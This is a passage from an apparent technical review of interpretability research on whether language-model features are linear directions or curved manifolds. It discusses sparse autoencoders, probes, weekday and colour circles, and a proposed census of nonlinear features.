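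Normalisation could even make peeling easier by bringing the next token up to full size after each subtraction. Csordás and colleagues included a normalisation step in their peeling probe and found that the probe learned much faster with it. However, normalisation hides absolute size, so a lone *b* stored at scale 0.16 would look the same as one stored at scale 1. It would also make subtraction harder in a transformer, because a component reads the normalised copy but writes to the original activation, whose scale it cannot access directly.

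The absolute length of activations does affect the output of some transformers. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved activations in Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, changing either their direction or their length. At the smallest distance, changing direction increased the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as changing length did. But at a larger distance, changing length reduced the model's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for changing direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of the sentence, but the correlation is 0.14, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in length. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, changing length increased the prediction error more than changing direction did.

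Some evidence suggests that reading features one at a time helps in a large model. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from SAEs. A standard SAE increased the model's loss by 0.10, while one that repeatedly finds a feature and subtracts it increased the loss by only 0.04. Vompa attributes the difference to the very unequal sizes of features in language models. The result suggests that a single linear reading misses things that peeling can recover, but it isn't evidence of an onion code, because both SAEs give each feature its own direction.

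State-space models such as Mamba are a more likely place to find onion codes, because they also compress a sequence into a running state. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how a Mamba block shrinks its old state at each step and adds the new input, with a gate that sets the balance. Unlike a GRU's gate, this gate depends only on the current input, so a single block cannot close it gradually over a list unless earlier blocks supply the position. But steady decay would produce a reversed onion code, with the newest token stored at the largest magnitude, which would suit repeating a list backwards.

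*Retrievit* (2026) provides the nearest experimental evidence. In that study, models with state-space blocks arranged position tokens along a spiral in a few dimensions, with neighbouring positions next to each other, while transformers did not. The spiral shows how these models represent positions, but not whether they store the items at those positions in shared directions, as the small GRUs do.

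## Are curved features made of many straight ones?

The position spirals in state-space models, like the circles for weekdays, are curves that fit into a few dimensions. Researchers have found feature manifolds of this kind in language models for colours, dates, temperatures and the number of characters in a line of text. They disagree about whether such a curve is a single feature, which a model stores and uses as a whole, or a pattern formed by many one-dimensional features that tend to be active together.

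### One circle, two descriptions

Imagine a model that places hues around a circle of radius 1. We can describe a hue with two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. We can also describe it with twelve directions, one every 30 degrees, and count each direction as a feature. The hue at 40 degrees falls between the directions at 30 and 60 degrees, and its activation is

*x* = 0.684*d*₃₀ + 0.347*d*₆₀

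At most two of the twelve features are active at once, so this is a sparse sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Using 3 or 360 directions would also work.

Every hue has its own direction, even though all the directions share one plane. The twelve-feature description represents the curve as a rule about which features can be active together and in what proportions. One can treat the circle as the feature and the twelve directions as an arbitrary way to divide it, or treat the directions as the features and the circle as only a pattern in their activity. Both descriptions produce exactly the same activations, so the same evidence can be cited for either view.

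Neither an SAE nor a plot of principal components can determine whether a curved feature is made of many straight ones. An SAE returns separate directions regardless of what the network stores. A plot of principal components shows a smooth curve whenever neighbouring features overlap enough, even if the network stores them separately.

### Treating the curve as the unit

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from the curve. If a model represents a quantity *z*, such as the year a song came out, its contribution to the activation is

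φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + …

where the *u*'s are fixed directions and the *f*'s are functions of the year. The shape of the curve determines which functions of the year a linear probe can read. On a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the year. A bend allows more. If year *t* sits at the point (*t*, *t*²), the weighted sum 2*a*·*t* − *t*² is highest when *t* = *a*, so two dimensions are enough to give every year *a* its own linear detector. These detectors are blunt, since neighbouring years score almost as high, and a curve that bends through more dimensions can support sharper ones.

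An ordinary regression probe tests one function that the researcher chose, usually the year itself. Modell's probe searches for the function that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression estimates the directions. He applied it to Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and of 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to read from the activations than the dates or coordinates themselves.

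These functions are defined only up to a rotation, so Modell rotated them to make each one close to zero for most inputs. After rotation, the five main functions of time roughly separated the decades, and many of the 32 functions of place picked out individual states. The same subspace can therefore look like a smooth curve or like a set of decade detectors. Modell considers curved manifolds compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. His method assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for release dates. Part of the curve may therefore reflect which kinds of songs and films were common in each period. An earlier paper by Modell and colleagues, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), approximated such manifolds with graphs that link neighbouring points.

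Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes with curves. The task was to continue text with a fixed line width, which requires predicting where each line will break. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total on a curved manifold of few dimensions.
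2. Attention heads "twist" this manifold to estimate how far away the end of the line is.
3. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a linear boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not.

An attention head compares two positions by applying a linear map to each and taking the inner product of the results. If character counts lay on a circle, a head could measure distance by rotating the current count forward by the angle for five characters. The inner product with the line width would then be largest when exactly five characters remained. The third step, deciding whether the next word fits, is simple if the remaining space *r* and the word's length *w* lie along perpendicular directions, because the weighted sum *w* − *r* is positive exactly when the word does not fit.

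Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the model. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. In their SAEs, families of features divided the counting manifold into ranges. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A linear map that twists the whole curve also acts on each of these features, so the mechanism can be described in terms of either the curve or the features. Gurnee and colleagues recommend combining the two descriptions.

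Another approach is to build the curve into the tool. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replaced the SAE's weighted sums with sums of squares. With two perpendicular directions *v*₁ and *v*₂, one unit of their autoencoder can compute

(*v*₁ · *x*)² + (*v*₂ · *x*)²

This is the squared distance from the centre of a plane, so it is the same everywhere on a circle around that centre. A single unit can therefore respond to a whole circular feature, and the position within the plane gives the feature's value. But squaring removes the sign, so the unit cannot distinguish *x* from −*x*.

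Units that could combine several directions reconstructed a small Qwen 3.5 model's activations better than units with one squared direction each. Five dimensions captured most of what a typical combined unit responded to, but this depended on a constraint that limited how many directions the units could combine. Without it, the units consistently used many dimensions. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether the model uses the structures they found.

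### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how a standard SAE represents activations that are sums of curves. They distinguish two ways it can represent a manifold. It can *capture* the manifold with a small, fixed group of directions that spans the whole subspace, such as two directions for a circle. Or it can *tile* the manifold with many directions, each active over a limited region, like the twelve hues.

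They prove a condition under which an SAE's dictionary can capture a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in *k* dimensions, *k* of the SAE's directions span those dimensions, and any two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2*k* − 1). If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, then an idealised decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. For a circle, *k* is 2, so the overlaps must be below 1/3. Neighbours among the twelve hue directions overlap by 0.87, far above this limit.

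Unlike a real SAE, the idealised decoder can use negative amounts of a direction. A real SAE therefore needs at least three directions instead of two to represent a circle centred on the origin, unless a constant offset shifts the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues tested what SAEs do in practice using artificial data built from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 directions to be active at once.

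The result depended on how many directions could be active at once. With few, the SAE spread each shape across unrelated groups of directions. With an intermediate number, compact groups captured the shapes. With a large number, many redundant directions responded to each point, which the researchers call *dilution*. The SAE captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active. That is surprisingly few, because four shapes of two or three dimensions need about ten coordinates in total.

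They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each, and examined manifolds for nine properties, including colour, temperature, age and year. For each manifold, they selected the most useful SAE directions one at a time and measured how much of the variation the selected directions explained. This amount levelled off only after they had selected considerably more directions than the manifold has dimensions, so none of the designs captured the manifolds compactly.

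The features covered overlapping regions. In most SAEs, some of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. The researchers conclude that current SAEs preserve the geometry but dilute it across many features. Someone who inspects one feature at a time would not see that the feature is part of a curve.

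Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping SAE directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss manifolds because the directions that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular to each other. They instead recorded only whether each feature was on or off and fitted an Ising model, a physics model with a coupling for every pair of features. The coupling is positive if one feature being on makes the other more likely to be on, after allowing for all the other features, and negative if it makes the other less likely. Couplings should be positive for captured manifolds, negative for cleanly tiled ones, and mixed for diluted ones.

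In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, while similarity of direction did not. Without labels, the method rediscovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

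### Circles that come from word statistics

None of this shows that a model treats the curve as a unit, because one-dimensional features can also produce a curve. In the formula for superposition, *x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, the curve could come from the arrangement of the directions *a* or from the pattern of the feature values *z*. Two papers show how each can happen.

To study the directions, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Every word was a separate feature with the value 0 or 1, so the data contained no curved features. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list of 10,000 values into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct it.

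The network assigns each word *i* a direction *w*ᵢ and reconstructs the word's value as

ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖²*f*ᵢ + the sum of ⟨*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ⟩*f*ⱼ over all other words *j* + *b*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the word's true value, *b*ᵢ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle term is the interference that superposition normally has to keep small. But if two words often appear together, interference between them helps. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive overlap between their directions pushes the reconstruction the right way.

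January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern, so their correlations form a cycle. A network with too few dimensions saves space by giving correlated words similar directions, which places neighbouring months next to each other and arranges all twelve in a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve learned directions formed the same circle as the principal components of the raw word data. A linear decoder could still recover the months almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

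Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages this arrangement. Storing each of 10,000 words at full strength and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, compared with only about 1,000 when correlated words share 1,000 dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues also showed that the circle depends on compression. They trained small networks with different numbers of dimensions on twelve artificial features, keeping the cyclic correlations between the features the same. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular and the circle vanished.

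This explanation fails for some other circles. Networks trained on modular addition develop circles even though no two numbers appear together more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish *presence-coding* features, which mark whether something is there, such as a word, from *value-coding* features, which give a quantity, such as a city's latitude, that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

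They trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the United States, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the data had no correlations that could produce a map. The network still learned a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to do the task. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

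The researchers then removed parts of the networks' representations and measured accuracy on both tasks:

| What remains | City positions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding dimensions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those dimensions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding dimensions made up less than a tenth of the total but accounted for most of the effect. They count against the idea that every circle is a by-product of compression, and against describing a circle as a set of separate detectors when the network computes with the circle's two coordinates. They are still consistent with linearity, because value-coding features are linear by definition.

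The distinction may also explain Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama has a circle of months but does not use it to add. The month circle could come largely from the statistics of text, while the circles for ordinary numbers look like value-coding features that the model needs for arithmetic.

### Rebuilding curves from atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, looked at the feature values instead. They treat the linear representation hypothesis as a scientific postulate that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, with directions distinct enough to recover the feature values. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this list is essentially the only efficient one. No other exact description uses fewer features per input, and any exact description with a shorter list needs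 at least twice as many for some inputs. They call the features on the list *atomic*.

If atomic features exist, SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. This is evidence against the common view that SAE features keep splitting into finer ones as the SAE grows.

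To show that curves are compatible with the theory, they rebuilt one from the calendar:

1. They gave the Gemini model 366 short texts, from "January 1" to "December 31", including February 29.
2. They ran the vectors through their largest SAE and kept only twelve features related to months.
3. They discarded the directions of those features, leaving a table with 366 rows and twelve columns of activations.
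4. They plotted the principal components of the table and compared the plot with one made from the original vectors.

The curved structure appeared in both plots. The table contained no directions, so the curve could not have come from neighbouring months having similar directions. It can come from overlapping activations instead. If late-January dates activate the January feature strongly and the February feature weakly, their rows lie between the two months, and twelve such overlaps form a loop. Peng and colleagues did the same with 374 colours and eight features. These colour features also responded to colours in multilingual text and in paintings, so they are not just artefacts of the colour codes used in the test.

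They chose the features and filtered the colours by inspection, so the demonstration shows that a curve can arise from a few SAE features but doesn't measure how often that happens. It is also consistent with the opposing view. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that tiles a real curve and reconstructs it well must preserve the curve's shape in its feature activations. We therefore can't tell, by rebuilding the curve from those activations, whether the model or the SAE divided it into pieces.

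The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle this either, because it requires every set of *K* features to be active together in some input. Month features might meet this condition, since a text can mention both January and July, but features for a quantity that has only one value at a time can't. For example, a line of text can't be both 10 and 60 characters long, so detectors for those lengths should never be active together. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one division of the counting curve over another.

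### What would separate the accounts

A continuous feature should have meaningful positions between its familiar values. The weekday circle did poorly on this test, because times of day hardly moved activations into the gaps between days. Bhalla and colleagues report better results for temperature in Llama. As they moved an activation between the average positions for neighbouring temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly. This suggests that temperature is a continuous feature, but the probabilities could also change smoothly if one feature faded out while another faded in. A better test would check whether the halfway point behaves like an intermediate temperature or like uncertainty between two temperatures.

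Another test is whether a network can represent values that were absent from its training. A network that computes a position on a curve should be able to place such a value, whereas a set of separate detectors would have no detector for it. The experiment with cities is only a partial test, because the network had trained on the cities that were held out from the probe. The same is true of the numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when they fitted their helix. Character counts would suit the full test, since the model builds each count by adding token lengths and could in principle reach a total that never occurred in training.

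Training more SAEs can also help tell whether the pieces are atomic or parts of a curve. If they are atomic, SAEs of different sizes and designs should find the same ones. If the SAE is cutting up a curve, the pieces should differ between SAEs while the curve stays the same. Bhalla and colleagues found the second pattern. Directions matched poorly across SAE designs, but positions on a given manifold matched closely. Dooms and colleagues found something similar with bilinear autoencoders that differed only in a sparsity penalty. Individual units agreed by 15 to 50%, while the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity.

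The 70% persistence that Peng and colleagues measured is an average over all kinds of features, most of which may not lie on curves, so it does not necessarily conflict with this. The months are also an easy case for atomic features, because language already divides the year into twelve named parts. Quantities without named parts, such as the length of a line, would be a more informative test.

The strongest evidence would come from how later layers use the feature. In Claude, attention heads transform the counting manifold as a whole. In Llama, the combined output of the addition neurons makes sense only as a point on a circle. Both cases favour treating the curve as the unit of explanation, even though the networks implement it with weighted sums and individual neurons.

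*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the question into a geometric measurement. The *tangent space* at an activation contains the directions in which it can move slightly and still be an activation the network produces. Suppose an activation is the sum of a sentiment feature, 3*c*, and a hue, *p*, on a circle centred on the origin. Strengthening the sentiment moves the activation along *c*, so 3*c* lies in the tangent space. The hue can only move around the circle, at right angles to *p*. Projecting the activation onto the tangent space therefore keeps 3*c* and removes *p*.

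For the hue circle, the test detects whether the supposed separate features can vary independently or are tied together by a curve. If the features at 30 and 60 degrees could vary independently, the tangent space would contain both of their directions, and the projection would keep *p*.

Mackey and colleagues checked the method on a small network that added numbers modulo 53 and also copied eight other inputs. The network stored the numbers on two circles and the other inputs along straight directions. Keeping only the tangent part of the activation preserved the copying but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged the copying. An SAE trained on the same activations used 22 of its 28 features to tile the surface formed by the two circles, which occupy four dimensions. A large number of SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the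 network itself uses that many.

They also applied the method to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the content they could interpret lay in the tangent part, except in artificial tasks with known curved geometry. This supports the view that straight features carry most of the readable information. But they measured interpretability with the J-lens, which may favour straight features because it uses a linear map to translate an activation into likely next words.

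The test also depends on a circle having a fixed radius. If moving outwards makes a hue stronger, the outward direction belongs to the tangent space, and the projection keeps the hue along with the straight features. The radius of the weekday circle in Llama varies with confidence, so this method could count it as linear.

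## How common are nonlinear features?

How common nonlinear features are depends on what we measure. We could measure the fraction of features that are nonlinear, the fraction of the variance in activations that they account for, or the fraction of the model's behaviour that depends on them, and these fractions can be very different.

Suppose a scheduling assistant has a layer with 1,000 features, of which 990 are single directions and 10 (1%) are circles for things like weekdays and hours. The circles are active in most conversations, so they account for 8% of the variance. When an engineer erases all ten, the assistant gets 70% of its bookings wrong. The circles could reasonably be called rare because there are so few of them, or essential because most bookings fail without them.

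A model can also have nonlinear features without being able to do the arithmetic they seem suited to. GPT-2 has circular features for days and months, which add to the count of nonlinear features, but it does no better than guessing on calendar arithmetic.

Even the number of nonlinear features depends on how we describe a feature. If we describe each of the ten circles as twelve directions, the layer has 1,110 features and none of them is circular. Gurnee and colleagues note that the two descriptions can be equivalent. A rate therefore means little until we define what counts as one feature and what makes a feature nonlinear.

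### Three circles in a thousand clusters

The search that found the weekday circle nearly produced a count of nonlinear features. Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2's SAE directions into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three circles by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check on the score. Three in 1,000 clusters is 0.3%, but they were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters. If all 25 others in the top 28 were genuine multidimensional features, the rate would be at least 2.8%. The ranking also depends on the formula. When they ranked the clusters on each index separately and kept the better position, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell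 to 105th.

Engels and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind. They offered four possible explanations:

- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions.
- Their clustering method may be too weak to find some features.
- There may not be many such features.

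Only the last explanation would mean that multidimensional features are rare. Later work gives some support to two of the others. The number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found spans nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot couldn't show all of it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping directions by similarity can also miss some manifolds. The GPT-2 search therefore probably missed some features, though nobody knows how many.

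### What a table of published studies can show

Another way to estimate the rate is to count published results. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists empirical studies of the linear representation hypothesis. Twelve entries report linear representations, five report nonlinear ones, and in one, the researchers found no linear representation for some relations.

Each entry is a group of results rather than a single feature, so the count of 12 linear and 5 nonlinear entries doesn't show that two thirds of features are linear. One entry covers seven concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge and deception, while another covers only token position in small recurrent networks. The nonlinear entries also include the weekday circles and the number helix, which count as linear on Olah's account if they add and scale. Reclassifying those two as linear would change the count to 14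 linear and 3 nonlinear without any new evidence.

The survey also covers only papers that explicitly discuss the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out influential work, such as a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning in which a linear probe recovered distances in a sentence's grammatical tree.

A more serious problem is that researchers chose which concepts to test and which tools to use in each study. Lee and colleagues also sort papers by how they use the hypothesis. Eleven give supporting examples and six give counterexamples, but nearly forty assume it to justify a method such as linear probing or an SAE. Lee and colleagues warn that unless researchers try a nonlinear alternative, they can't rule out that it would have worked better.

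In preliminary tests for *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes read directions and angles more accurately than linear ones. The researchers still used linear probes in the main experiments, partly because both kinds led to the same conclusions about the models. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone surveying the literature could easily count the result as another success for linear probes.

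*PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small nonlinear ones, concept by concept, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both kinds of probe are nearly perfect on easy concepts, such as the register of a text, and close to chance on hard ones, such as some syntactic properties. A few hard concepts fail the benchmark's linearity test, which requires the linear probe to score within 0.02 of the nonlinear one, but both probes are near chance on those concepts too.

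Nonlinear probes did not succeed on many of the concepts that linear probes failed on. They should have if features like disc colour in Othello were common among these concepts. This is good evidence against one kind of hidden nonlinearity, but not against all kinds, because ordinary nonlinear probes also failed on the onion codes in small recurrent networks.

### Facts that no linear map recovers

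The best-known evidence of a wider problem comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They collected 47 relations, including a person's instrument, a country's capital and a fruit's colour, and tested them mainly on GPT-J.

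For each relation, they tried to replace the model's calculation with a single linear map:

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation for the subject at a middle layer, and *o* is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W* describes how small changes in *s* change *o*, averaged over eight examples. The vector *b* is a constant shift, and β corrects *W*, which underestimates the size of the changes. The map is *faithful* for a new subject if it gives the same first token of the answer as the full model.

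The map was faithful for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations, but it failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. Changing the layer or the eight examples did not help.

The remaining 52% of relations are not all cases of nonlinear storage. Many had a partial fit, and for almost all relations, inverting the map to edit the subject's activation worked more often than using the map to predict the answer. More importantly, the experiment tests the calculation from subject to answer, which can be nonlinear even if every feature involved is a direction. The model might look up a chief executive's name only in later layers, so the earlier activation would identify the company but not yet contain the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the range of possible names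 may be too large to encode linearly at one layer, and that the model may use a more complicated procedure over several layers. The company result therefore suggests a nonlinear calculation but does not identify a nonlinear feature.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why some relations have good linear maps. They counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms and examined versions of the models saved during training.

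The study measured linearity by how often an edit based on a linear map produced the intended answer. This score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. Linear maps were consistently good, with an average success rate above 90%, once that average reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It did not matter whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training.

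The models are also more accurate on frequent facts, so a poor linear map may just mean that the model hasn't learned the relation. Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy far exceeded the linear score for only two of 24 relations, the products made by a company and the constellation a star belongs to. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

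Two of the 24 relations are exceptions, or about 8%, far less than the 52% one might infer from the earlier study. But this is a share of relations rather than facts, and both exceptions are rare in the training data. If most of the facts a model can recall appeared rarely in its training data, a sample of famous capitals and musicians will make its knowledge look more linear than it is. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. They also do not know how the models recall the two exceptions.

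### The part that sparse autoencoders miss

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but it appears to level off above zero. If activations were only sparse sums of directions, we might expect the error to keep shrinking, so the remaining error could contain nonlinear features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation *x*:

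SAE error = *Bx* + remainder

They called *Bx* the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They tested SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting each matrix on 150,000 activations and evaluating it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, which they summarise as about half.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active directions stayed the same. A better method for choosing which directions to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Restoring the nonlinear part recovered some of the model's lost predictive performance, roughly in proportion to its size.

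This remainder is "nonlinear" only in the sense that a weighted sum of the activation's entries cannot predict it, so it is not a measure of nonlinear features. A circle that has a plane to itself doesn't meet this definition, because projecting the activation onto the plane is a linear operation and returns the circle exactly. If an SAE missed the whole circle, the circle would therefore appear in the linear error.

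Engels and colleagues suggest that most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE itself. An SAE uses a nonlinear rule to decide which directions are active, so its mistakes need not be a linear function of the activation. To test this, they used one SAE's output as artificial activations with known features, then added random noise either to these activations or to the SAE's reconstruction of them. Noise in the reconstruction correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of the error introduced by the SAE. Noise in the activations correlated at only 0.14 with that estimate, but at 0.98 with their estimate of dense content that an SAE cannot learn.

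The separation was imperfect, so some of the nonlinear error may still come from the model's activations. Random noise is also a crude substitute for a structured code such as an onion representation. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to use the size of the nonlinear error to estimate how common nonlinear features are.

One result from the same work favours the view that most features are linear. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are each either on or off, a weighted sum of its entries can predict its squared length. In the models, this prediction was almost perfect. Circular features centred on the origin would make the prediction less accurate, because any weighted sum averages to zero around such a circle while the squared length stays the same. But a circle displaced from the origin, like the rim of a cone, would still allow an accurate prediction.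 The weekday feature in GPT-2 is roughly cone-shaped, so the models could have many features like it and still produce this result.

### Features that work in pairs

An SAE may also miss what happens when features combine. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example that "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". He argues that networks have a dual encoding, in which one part represents which concepts are present and another represents how they combine.

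Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 directions on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict the SAE's error from the SAE's features. This component had a linear part, which was a weighted sum of feature values, and a nonlinear part based on products of features. Together they reduced the error by 23.4%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the linear part and 4.5% from the nonlinear part.

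He then trained the SAE and both parts jointly, which reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. He also put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much closer its predictions came to its original predictions. The table gives the improvement from each part.

| Training and measure | Linear part | Products | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, shift in predictions | 29.8% | 0.9% | 29.8% |
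| Joint, shift in predictions | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Joint, next-token loss | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

Used alone, the products achieve a sixth of the total improvement in predictions with 3% of the parameters, a figure Claflin emphasises. Added to the linear part, they improve predictions by only one percentage point, and he acknowledges that the gains largely overlap.

Even a large gain from products would not show that the model stores features nonlinearly. Suppose *z*₁ is surprise and *z*₂ is birthday, and the activation is

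*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*a*₃

The last term is a nonlinear function of the first two features, but it has its own direction, *a*₃. If we count the combination as a feature, "happy surprise", the activation is again a sum of one-dimensional features, and a larger SAE might find the third direction. Claflin acknowledges that larger SAEs could learn some of the combinations that his linear part captures.

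He also found a combined feature whose manipulation had a non-additive effect on formal and emotional words (*p* = 0.027). This is evidence that such interactions can affect behaviour, but it gives little indication of how common they are, because he selected the feature from 7,500 for its strong response to the same two categories.

### Who chooses the concepts

Selection effects other than the choice of probe also favor linear features. Researchers often study familiar facts, and Merullo's results suggest that models represent these in an unusually linear way. Researchers may also stop looking once they find a direction that works. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without capturing everything the model uses to represent refusal. Researchers who find such a direction will count refusal as linear even if the model also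 represents it on a manifold that nobody has looked for.

Researchers who look for curves have their own biases. They often study days and months because these repeat, so a circle is the obvious shape to expect, and small networks trained on modular arithmetic had already produced circles. The SAE search in GPT-2 didn't use calendar labels, but people still had to recognise the shapes in the plots, and a ring of weekdays is easier to spot than an unfamiliar surface in five dimensions.

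The evidence is more mixed for concepts that have an order but do not repeat. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared several of them in three models. For the depth of nested brackets and the column number in a table, a single principal component captured more than 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers, but the points still followed a curve. Other concepts needed more dimensions. The concepts fell into the same tiers in all three models, so the differences seem to depend more on the concept than on the model.

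Attempts to explain curves with one-dimensional features are also selective. Peng and colleagues picked eight colour features by inspection. These ranked between 6th and 16th among the features most often active on colours, and the selection left out several others in that range.

Tools built to find manifolds can also bias estimates of how common nonlinear features are. Dooms and colleagues made one of the closest attempts at a general estimate, studying how prevalent multidimensional geometry is in layer 18 of a Qwen 3.5 model. When they applied a sparsity penalty, most units of their bilinear autoencoder had very few dimensions, while a smaller number had more. They conclude that dominant concepts are often approximately linear but that nonlinear structure is abundant around them. However, the units' low dimensionality depended on a constraint built into the autoencoder.

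### Designing a census

A survey that could settle the rate would have to choose its concepts before anyone knew their shape. The definition proposed by Lee and colleagues, which makes a separate claim about each feature, is a good basis. A census could then proceed as follows:

1. Draw random passages from ordinary text and list the properties of each passage that affect which word should come next. Sample concepts from that list, with enough rare ones to estimate their rate separately.
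2. For each concept, fit a single direction, a small linear subspace, a nonlinear probe and a probe that peels off one item at a time. Give them the same data, and run them on an untrained network to see how much they can learn by themselves.
3. Edit the activation in the corresponding ways and check whether the model's output changes as it would if the concept had really changed.
4. Record concepts that no method can read or edit as undecided, instead of counting them as linear or nonlinear.
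5. Report the results by number of concepts, by share of variance and by effect on the model's predictions.

Comparing all four methods matters because a linear probe can identify each weekday even though the days form a circle. A comparison between linear and nonlinear probes, like the one in *PoolBench*, would therefore classify weekdays as linear. Editing matters because a model may contain a circle that it does not use. GPT-2, for example, seems not to use its circle when it does calendar sums.

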